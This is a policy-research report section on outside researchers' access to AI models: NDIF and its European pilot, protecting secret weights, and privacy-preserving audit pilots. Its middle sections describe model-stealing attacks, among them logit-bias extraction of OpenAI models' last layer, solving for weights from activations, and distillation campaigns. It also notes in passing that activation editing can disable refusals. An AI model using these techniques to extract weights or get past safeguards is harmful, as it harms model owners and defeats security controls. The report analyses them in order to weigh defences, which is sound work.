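On its home page, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These are the project's own round figures, and the citation count is a poor measure of how many people run experiments on the service. NDIF also has a partnership with PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, to build its user community. In 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report on the national programme that shares AI computing with researchers, still described what NDIF "will provide", but NDIF announces on its own site that the service is available now. It is probably best described as a working service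 that is still young.

### The European pilot

NDIF publishes its server software, so others can build the same service. A German-led team did so in 2025, in cooperation with the NDIF developers. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's pilot, which ran from 12 May to 25 June at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. The team gave 16 researchers in seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, free use of a server with eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs. The three main models on offer were GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, and two versions of Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

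Use grew slowly and then passed 700 requests on one day in late June. Participants gave the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. All participants wanted to keep their access.

The team that ran the server also ran the survey. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few participants gave feedback. They don't give the number, but the reported split of a half, a third and one person adds up exactly if six people answered, and the paper's other percentages also fit six. If so, the ratings come from a little over a third of the group, most likely its keener members.

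The complaints are more informative because they concern specific faults. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. Models occasionally froze, and some crashed when split across several GPUs. Two models could not share a GPU, so each GPU's spare memory went unused. Users wanted automatic retries after a lost connection and the ability to switch models during a session.

They also mostly worked with GPT-2, whose small version runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-weight model. They used the largest model only occasionally. The pilot was short and people tend to learn a new tool on something simple, so this may not last. Still, it is a reason to doubt that free hardware alone would close the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in the literature.

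The team also tried to move NDIF to a university supercomputer with AMD chips. The change of chip caused fairly little trouble, but the supercomputer's rules were harder to deal with. It gives out computing time in limited slots, while NDIF has to run continuously. For security reasons, it also barred Docker, the packaging software that NDIF relies on.

### What a company would have to change

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation. They add that companies could technically adopt the same approach while keeping their weights secret. That may well be right, but the present service was built for weights that are already public, and several of its features would be unsafe or useless with secret ones:

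- The researcher's computer begins by downloading the skeleton, which gives away the model's architecture. A company would have to accept that or try to disguise the names and shapes of the layers.
- Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to model parameters among NNsight's features. The existing safeguard protects the original parameters from alteration by giving users a copy, but a thief would be just as happy with the copy. The company would have to block any request that reads weights directly.
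- Researchers decide for themselves what to save. The company would need rules about which values may leave, in what quantity and at what precision, and a program or a person to enforce them.
- A researcher's operations run right beside the weights. On NDIF, a flaw in the barrier between them might spoil someone else's experiment. With a secret model it could expose the company's main asset.
- Hugging Face's permission system would no longer do. The company would have to check users itself, partly because someone who can change activations may be able to switch off a model's refusals without ever taking a copy.

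As a partial answer, Bau (2024), who directs NDIF, proposes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* to limit how much data can leave the server and to forbid users by contract from extracting weights. If the model is very large and the outgoing bandwidth is low, copying it would use all the users' combined capacity for months or years, and an attentive host would notice.

The arithmetic partly supports his argument. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the host capped downloads at 10 gigabytes a day across all users, downloading the weights would take 200 days even if nobody else downloaded anything. By comparison, the activation in the Louvre experiment takes about 8 kilobytes, and the answer is one word.

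Such a cap would hamper other kinds of research. The activations for one token at a single layer of the 70-billion-weight Llama take about 16 kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes would cover roughly 600,000 tokens a day, shared among all users. That is very little for training an interpretability tool on millions of examples. Bau replies that researchers can do such work on the server and download only the result. But users of the European pilot found that it didn't support dictionary learning, a common kind of training, and slow downloads were among their main complaints even without a deliberate cap. A cap also limits only the number of bytes downloaded, so it offers less protection if someone can reconstruct weights from the values that the server legitimately returns.

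Bau imagines a network of hosts, some with technical protection against theft and others that both sides trust because they compete with neither. He suggests the NSF service as the first neutral host. A company would probably hesitate to put its most valuable model on a shared academic cluster. NDIF publishes its server code with set-up instructions, so the company could instead run the software on its own machines and keep the weights there.

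A company worried about foreign intelligence services would need much stronger protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and "data diodes", which are one-way data links. RAND believes such facilities can be built today with proven technology. But a research service has to run outside researchers' code and return results, so it needs at least one outgoing path, and the rules about what may leave on that path would matter as much as the partitions.

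None of these changes looks impossible. It may be harder to explain why a company would make them, given the staff time and the risk. Bau argues that outsiders who can see inside a model will build better products on it and find problems that its makers did not anticipate. He has an obvious stake in the idea, and NDIF and eDIF have not tested it, because neither has hosted a closed model.

### What the user takes on trust

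Researchers who use NDIF also rely on the host to load the model they asked for, at the stated precision, and to carry out their operations correctly. If the model's weights are open, they could check some of this by downloading the weights of a single layer, running it on the input activations that NDIF reports, and comparing the result with the reported output, allowing for small rounding differences. The largest Llama models have many layers, so running one layer is much easier than running the whole model. If the weights are secret, researchers would need some other proof of which model is running.

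Mistakes are more likely than fraud at present. A university that hosts public models gains nothing by faking an activation, but software that splits a model over several chips and reassembles its values can go wrong, as the crashes in the European pilot showed. Researchers will notice a crash, but a wrong number that looks reasonable could end up in a published paper.

The host can also read the prompts and operations the researcher sends, which together reveal her experiment and perhaps her hypothesis. On an academic service, the main worry is that other scientists could reach her result first. The risk is greater if the host is the company whose model she is auditing, since it could prepare the model for her tests. Bau raises a similar concern about businesses, which do not want to give their training data to a model developer that may be a competitor. This is one of his reasons for wanting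 neutral hosts.

Finally, users need the model to stay the same so that they can repeat earlier experiments. This conflicts with an advantage Bau sees in hosted models, which is that the provider can update them automatically when someone discovers a new risk. A host could keep the old version for vetted researchers after withdrawing it from everyone else, but it would have to store a model with a known flaw and keep hardware free to run it.

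## How much of a model can leak through a research interface

In 2024, two teams showed that ordinary answers from a commercial API can reveal exact facts about a model's weights, even though the weights never leave the server. One team recovered an entire layer. The leak comes from a property of the model's last layer, and similar reasoning applies to the activations that a research interface returns.

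### The last layer

By the time a prompt reaches the last layer, the model has turned it into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$ to produce one logit for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden width, $d$. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for instance, has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

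Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that three prompts lead to the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The researcher sees neither these nor $W$. She sees only the logits, one column per prompt:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 3 & 4 & 10 \\ 0 & 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any column she adds will also be a mixture of the first two, because the model computes each column from only two hidden numbers. From this pattern, she can conclude that the hidden width is two. In linear algebra terms, the rank of $Q$ cannot exceed $d$. With a real model, she would collect answers until each new column was a mixture of the earlier ones, apart from rounding error.

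She also learns $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, because the first two columns of $Q$ equal $W$ times a 2 × 2 matrix of unknown hidden states. She cannot recover $W$ exactly by collecting more logits. For any invertible matrix $G$, a model with the layer $WG$ and the hidden states $G^{-1}h$ would give the same answers, since $(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$.

### Extracting a layer from OpenAI's models

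In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this on six open models whose widths are public. For five, the result was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By combining the two features, the team could rebuild the full list a few tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, it applied the method to five of the company's models:

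| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team later deleted the data.

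The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, but a model's width hints at its overall size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at no more than 4,650. They guessed that it was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two, and that about 7 billion weights were active at a time. Outsiders cannot check this guess without the number that OpenAI withheld.

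OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. So the leak now matters mainly when evaluators ask for more access than customers get, such as the log-probabilities in AL2.

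### Below the last layer

Attempts to go further have run into high costs. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The possible hidden states then form a sphere, which the layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Someone who finds the ellipsoid's exact shape can undo all the mixing in $W$ except a rotation.

The number of answers needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the price grows faster still. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimate a price of about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They computed the ellipsoid for a model with 1 million weights, but by their rough extrapolation, doing so for one with 70 billion would take thousands of years.

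Some of a model's weights may also be impossible to recover from its outputs. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix could change without altering any output. Versions of the model that differ only in this way give identical answers, so no number of questions can tell them apart. This preprint by one independent researcher proves nothing about realistic models, but it offers a plausible reason why the 2024 attack stopped at one layer.

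### When researchers can read activations

White-box access removes much of this protection, because the researcher can see the numbers on both sides of a layer. If she can read the toy model's hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) as well as its logits, the first row $(a, b)$ of $W$ has to satisfy

$$a + 2b = 1, \qquad 3a + b = 3$$

The only solution is $a = 1$, $b = 0$. The other rows can be solved in the same way, which leaves no unknown mixing. Recovering any linear layer $y = Ax$ with $n$ inputs takes $n$ input-output pairs whose inputs are linearly independent. If she makes the inputs the columns of a matrix $X$ and the corresponding outputs the columns of $Y$, then $A = YX^{-1}$.

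Real models have nonlinear steps between their linear ones, but most of their weights are in the linear steps. An interface that shows the values before and after each linear step would let someone solve for the weights one step at a time. Permission to change activations makes this easier, since a user can then test directions that ordinary prompts never reach.

Published examples of such extraction are small or partial. Carlini and colleagues cite one study that copied a two-layer network almost exactly from its gradients, and another that recovered a private last layer on top of a public model. A third found that a program running on the same server as a language model can determine the sizes of all its hidden layers, which is a concern for services like NDIF that run researchers' operations beside the model.

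Reconstructing weights doesn't avoid a limit on bytes, however. A linear step with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, which fill 134 megabytes at two bytes each. The 8,192 input-output pairs needed to solve for them fill 268 megabytes, twice as much as a direct copy. A user who chooses the inputs needs to download only the outputs, but those alone are as large as the weights. Nobody can recover $N$ bits of unpredictable weights from fewer than $N$ bits of answers. A cap on everything that leaves the server therefore protects more than a rule that only forbids reading weights directly.

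### How long a copy takes

The arithmetic behind Bau's download cap has a general form. If the smallest useful copy of a model has $N$ bits and the interface releases at most $Q$ bits a day, copying takes at least

$$t \geq \frac{N}{Q}$$

days. One terabyte at one gigabyte a day takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1{,}000$$

days, or nearly three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

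A thief may accept a slightly worse copy. Weights stored at 16 bits each still work fairly well at 4 bits, which cuts the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the time to 250 days. If the holder sets the quota per user, ten people working together need 25 days.

### Distillation

This bound does not apply to a rival who doesn't need the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so the answers only have to convey how the teacher behaves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists "model theft" and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks. The distinction is useful because a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

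Hiding logits does little to prevent distillation. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass the new skill to a fresh copy of the original model. Training the copy on the trained model's top few logits for each prompt recovered 12% of the skill, and training it on all the logits recovered 56%. Training it on the written solutions, the kind of output every customer receives, recovered 96%, probably because the solutions set out the reasoning step by step. The trained model had only 0.6 billion weights, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

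American companies say Chinese competitors already use distillation on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" in a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

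On September 8, the US National Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

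All of these claims come from competitors or their government. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

If Anthropic's figures are right, a quota would help little. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Assuming 4 kilobytes of text per exchange, the whole campaign took 64 gigabytes, but each account averaged less than 3 megabytes in total, far below a limit of one gigabyte a day for each user.

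The accused companies allegedly used customer accounts, so shutting out researchers would not have stopped them. Research access adds risk mainly where it lifts the normal restrictions. Even the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale includes the model's raw reasoning text, which could be more useful to a rival than log-probabilities.

### Defences and the research they prevent

After the 2024 attack, the simplest defence was to remove logit bias, or to forbid it in the same request as log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues found extraction ten times cheaper when an attacker could use both. Removing logit bias deprives researchers of a way to steer the model's output, and removing log-probabilities would also deprive them of a check on which model they are querying. Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2024 that the space of possible logits identifies a model, like a signature.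 If the logits change but the space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

Their 2025 paper suggests that a trusted third party could hold the exact shape of the ellipsoid and use it to confirm that an answer came from the right model. This would partly address the researcher's fear that the company has substituted another model, although a company could alter the lower layers and keep the signature by leaving the last layer unchanged. Plain text can also help identify a model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

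A separate quota for each user hampers large evaluations and the training of interpretability tools. It also encourages people to open extra accounts. A company can prevent this by pooling everyone's usage, but then it has to track all users' queries, which Carlini and colleagues consider a privacy risk.

Rounding outputs or adding noise to them makes the recovered weights less accurate, but does less to hide the architecture. In Khilar's toy model, the width could still be recovered when the noise was as large as the logits, while the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the logits that hide the width, though they may make the answers worse. Imprecise outputs also hinder research on rare behaviour. If an interface rounds probabilities to two decimal places, a dangerous reply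 that occurs once in 10,000 attempts appears as zero, although a product with millions of users might give it every day. Carlini and colleagues describe how to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768, but this would mislead an honest auditor as well as a thief.

A stricter interface returns only summaries, such as a model's accuracy over 10,000 prompts. This suits researchers who know in advance what they want to measure, but it prevents anyone from searching activations for something unexpected, which is a large part of interpretability. The holder also has to review each request, because a user who can define her own summaries could ask for one weight at a time, or subtract two averages as in the newborn example.

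Logging helps a holder spot suspicious patterns and trace a leak. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected, which files they opened and what operations they ran. But attackers can often evade automatic detection. Martindale also reports that rivals can buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop than a direct campaign. Logging also makes it harder for auditors to keep their tests confidential.

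All these measures are easier to run with a small group of vetted users. The company can give each user only the functions their project needs, set accounts to close automatically, and use contracts to add legal penalties for misuse. But vetting tends to exclude researchers who have no institution to vouch for them, and a company that does the vetting itself can also turn away its critics.

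## Sending queries to platform data: the Christchurch Call and OpenMined pilot

In 2022 and 2023, governments, technology companies and the non-profit OpenMined tested a way for outside researchers to study social media recommendations without seeing users' data. The researchers wrote code, and the platforms ran it on their own servers and returned only summaries. In 2026, Anthropic tried something similar with conversations between Claude and its users. Both projects applied the summaries-only approach to real confidential data, with researchers trying to answer real questions, but neither gave outsiders a model's weights or let them send their own inputs to the system they were studying.

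### From a terrorist attack to a software trial

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and online companies promise to work against terrorist and violent extremist content. Members also agreed to review whether their algorithms steer users towards such content.

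A recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, learns from users' reactions to its own earlier picks. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) warned that this loop could lead people towards ever narrower content. They concluded that only the companies can use the best methods for studying this effect, and spent a year looking for a company willing to run a pilot.

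Twitter had published a study of how its service amplified political content, but its *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* acknowledges that other researchers could do little to replicate the findings with the aggregate data the company could safely release. To address this, Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had already started a partnership with OpenMined to give outsiders a private way to query Twitter's internal data, as described in OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*.

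This partnership led to the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced in September 2022. OpenMined would build the software. RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) reports that the work would take nine months and cost about US$1.5 million, paid by New Zealand and Microsoft. OpenMined puts Microsoft's pledge at $500,000. Facebook and Google did not take part.

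### What became of Twitter's part

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, about five weeks after the announcement. The NZ Herald quotes an opinion article from that November by Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information systems researcher at Victoria University. He said Musk had quickly fired members of the ethics team and Vijaya Gadde, the executive who spoke for Twitter at the launch. He wrote that "the entire team the New Zealand government was planning to work with disappeared" and doubted that the planned work would happen.

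In December, Macron announced that Twitter would stay in the Christchurch Call, and New Zealand's representative confirmed it. The company, now called X, was still a member in January 2025, according to The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025). But a company can belong to the Call without taking part in the pilot. *OpenMined*, the organisation's entry in a British government collection of AI assurance techniques, lists deployments only at LinkedIn and Dailymotion by the end of the first phase on 11 November 2023.

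Beers and Toner (2025) give a different account in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, which mentions "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn" in the same phase. They may be thinking of the earlier partnership, which is a case study in a United Nations guide to privacy technologies (2023). OpenMined's accounts of the completed audits contain no Twitter results, so Twitter very probably dropped out before the four researchers could query its data. The dismissals are the most likely reason, although neither side seems to have explained it publicly.

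The reasons for choosing the other two platforms are also poorly documented, but one may be that each had a connection to someone behind the initiative. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Dailymotion is a French video site. These connections probably helped the trial happen, but they also make the trial weak evidence of how a reluctant platform would behave.

### From mock data to an answer

OpenMined's software is called PySyft, a free library for the programming language Python. At Dailymotion, a study went roughly as follows:

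1. Dailymotion put the data it had chosen on a secure server under its own control. The records linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. It gave the researchers mock data with the same structure, so that they could write and debug their code without touching the real records.
3. The researchers submitted the code with a research question and an explanation of their method. They wanted to know whether the algorithms amplified sexual or violent videos.
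4. Dailymotion's staff read the proposal and could approve or refuse it.
5. After approval, the code ran on the real data and the researchers received the result.

Human review makes PySyft slower than NDIF, which carries out requests automatically. But it suits a platform that wants to see requests before approving them, and the two sides can work at different times and from different countries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the researchers never saw any of the data, so they avoided the heavy legal liability that usually comes with it.

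The mock data caused the most trouble. In OpenMined's own account of the experiments, *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) report that LinkedIn's mock data were smaller and cleaner than the real data. The mock values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real ones had long tails and many outliers. An average that looks stable on the mock data can depend on a few very active accounts in the real data. The researchers had to send repeated requests to learn what the real data looked like before they could finish their analysis. Even so, Wagh and colleagues think the queries would have been impossible without mock data.

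### Adding noise to a count

Reading the code does not catch every leak, as the newborn example showed, so LinkedIn also required differential privacy, which adds random noise to every answer. The researchers had to write their queries with OpenDP, an open-source library for differentially private calculations, and LinkedIn set a privacy budget for each query, according to the OpenDP project.

The standard method for a count is the Laplace mechanism. If the true count is $c$, the platform releases

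$$\tilde{c} = c + \eta, \qquad p(\eta) = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\, e^{-\epsilon |\eta|}$$

The noise $\eta$ is usually small and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its scale is $1/\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy. Because adding or removing one row changes a count by at most 1, any published answer is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely with a given row in the data as without it.

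Suppose a researcher asks how many rows show a job advertisement to a lawyer in a certain town, and the true answer is 412. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a scale of 2. The chance that it exceeds some size $t$ in either direction is $e^{-\epsilon t}$, so it stays within

$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{0.5} \approx 6$$

of the truth 95% of the time. She might receive 409. If she then asks for the same count without one particular lawyer, who has a single row, the true answer is 411 and she might receive 413. Subtracting gives −4, which tells her almost nothing about whether he was there.

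The guarantee also limits what she can learn from a single answer. Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, someone who thought it 50% likely that his row was in the count could end up at most 62% sure. But the limit loosens with every query that covers him, because the privacy costs add up:

$$\epsilon_{\text{total}} = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_k$$

After two such queries she could be up to 73% sure, and after ten, over 99%. If she could ask the same question 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average would usually round to 412. A platform therefore has to stop answering once the total reaches a limit. With a total budget of 1, a researcher could ask one question and get an answer within about 3 of the truth, or ask ten and get answers each within about 30.

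LinkedIn's data covered 18 industries. If each row belongs to only one industry, a table with all 18 counts uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, because each row affects only one number in the table.

The loss of accuracy hardly matters for large groups, since an error of 30 in a count of a million is 0.003%. But the same error would hide a post that appeared in 20 sessions. This is a problem for the Christchurch Call, which was founded in response to a terrorist attack, because extremist material may well be that rare in a given dataset.

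The guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. Each LinkedIn row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session, so someone who opened the site 40 times could have 40 rows. Protecting that person, rather than one visit, would take 40 times as much noise. In the example, the error would grow from 6 to about 240, more than half of the true count. OpenDP does not specify which unit LinkedIn protected or what values of $\epsilon$ it chose, and without both, an outsider can't judge how strong the protection was.

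Per-user privacy budgets, like download quotas, are weaker if users cooperate. *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study* describes such budgets in PySyft 0.6, an earlier version. Four colleagues with a budget of 1 each could together reach a privacy loss of 4.

Dailymotion's practice is less clear. OpenMined's entry in the British collection describes all results as differentially private, but Wagh and colleagues say that LinkedIn required noise while Dailymotion relied on manual approval of each query. Yet they also call one of the Dailymotion measures differentially private. Perhaps the researchers added noise to some results although Dailymotion didn't require it. The two platforms may therefore not have given their users the same mathematical protection.

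### What the four researchers found

Three of the researchers worked from the United States and one from Britain. They queried about 70 million rows from LinkedIn and 10 million recommendation records from Dailymotion. In the LinkedIn data, they examined differences between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected the distribution of job advertisements. In the Dailymotion data, they compared how three algorithms treated videos with different "suggestiveness" scores, which combine sexual and violent content.

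They also measured how unequally each platform spread its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them. Wagh and colleagues report these results:

| Platform and algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
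| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The difference between Dailymotion's two algorithms is large, while LinkedIn's AI ranker differs so little from its traditional one that the gap may be due to chance. OpenMined concludes from such figures that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion does, but the two platforms' figures aren't directly comparable. LinkedIn's data contain only the top post in each session, while Dailymotion's contain video recommendations in general. Professional posts and videos may also differ in how concentrated their audiences are, regardless of the algorithm.

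Technology, finance and law had two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of American jobs, while service and government work had a much smaller share of posts than of jobs. These differences probably reflect who uses LinkedIn more than any bias in its algorithm, though Wagh and colleagues treat them as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. To show that the algorithm caused the differences, the researchers would need to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

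Dailymotion's algorithm A, which handled 77% of the traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while algorithms B and C handled only videos with suggestiveness scores below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think that Dailymotion may have separated the content deliberately, to protect advertisers or comply with regulations. Beers and Toner summarise the audit more reassuringly, saying that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Both descriptions can be true, but the score was Dailymotion's own, so the researchers depended on the company's definition of what they were measuring.

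A Dailymotion engineer could probably have explained the cut-off quickly. Knott and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that privacy technology is no substitute for talking to the engineers who build a recommender system, and that these talks should continue after the technology is in place.

The first phase was planned to take nine months but ended nearly 14 months after the announcement. The delay is not surprising, since Twitter's team was gone within weeks and OpenMined had to build the software and deploy it at two other companies. In its entry from that period, OpenMined also warned that PySyft was not yet ready for private data without OpenMined's help, so other platforms could not repeat the exercise just by installing it. It is unclear how the final cost compared with the planned $1.5 million. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described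 a global research network as something participants hoped to build in future phases.

### Studying the log instead of the recommender

The four researchers studied logs of what the recommenders had done. They did not get the weights, and they couldn't test what the system would recommend to an invented user, which even black-box access allows. A log contains only what happened to real users under the algorithms the platform chose to run.

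The question behind the initiative is whether recommenders draw people towards extremism. To find out, a researcher would want to follow users over time and compare them with similar users who got different recommendations, which is an experiment a platform can run. An outsider can look for patterns in a log, but will find it hard to tell whether the algorithm changed people's interests or followed them. The published findings concern jobs, suggestive videos and inequality, and do not answer the question about extremism.

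PySyft can connect to a company's internal tools as well as its logs, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used it with OpenMined to study a non-public language model. So the pilot's limits came largely from what the platforms put on the server. OpenMined criticises company-built APIs, the usual alternative, because they let the company decide which audits are possible. But LinkedIn and Dailymotion also chose the data in the pilot, and Beers and Toner point out that the model's owner could approve or deny every research question in OpenMined's deployments up to then.

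Differential privacy also does not protect a company's business secrets. A noisy average over 10 million records still shows what share of traffic each algorithm handles, so a company that considers this figure confidential has to refuse the query. OpenMined nevertheless claims that the pilot shows privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight". The claim is reasonable for privacy when the questions are about broad patterns among users. On intellectual property, the pilot shows only that two companies were comfortable with the particular questions they approved.

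### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, studied conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outside researchers of an AI company's own usage data.

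Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from the ordinary Claude chat service, and METR's came from Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic left out business customers, so the results don't show how companies use Claude through its business plans or API.

The teams used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers into clusters, which Claude then names and describes. The software drops clusters with too few users or conversations. Researchers see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations.

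Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how much control the company kept. Its staff helped the teams phrase their questions, its lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed the final versions, and its own researchers ran the analysis and read every cluster before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the free-text clusters in each study, mainly because the descriptions showed how users had bypassed Claude's safeguards. They also withheld one of Oxford's questions entirely because they suspected its wording had produced misleading clusters.

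Anthropic accepted limits as well. By contract, it could review the work only for user privacy, information that helps people break its rules, confidential company information and accuracy, and the teams could publish findings that embarrassed it. It gave reasons for each change and released the teams' data publicly, so others can check their conclusions against the same clusters. The accounts of the Christchurch pilot describe no commitments as firm as these.

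The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, although cheerful users may also make Claude warmer. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic published before Oxford and METR had finished their write-ups.

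All of this depends on Claude's reading of the conversations, and nobody can check that reading against the text. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Cluster descriptions also sometimes exaggerate safety issues. METR partly checked its measure by comparing Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. Such a check would be harder for something like a user's mood.

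Anthropic had the teams rehearse on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read in full. This caused much the same problem as LinkedIn's mock data. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked in rehearsal produced misleading categories in the real study. Anthropic's own researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

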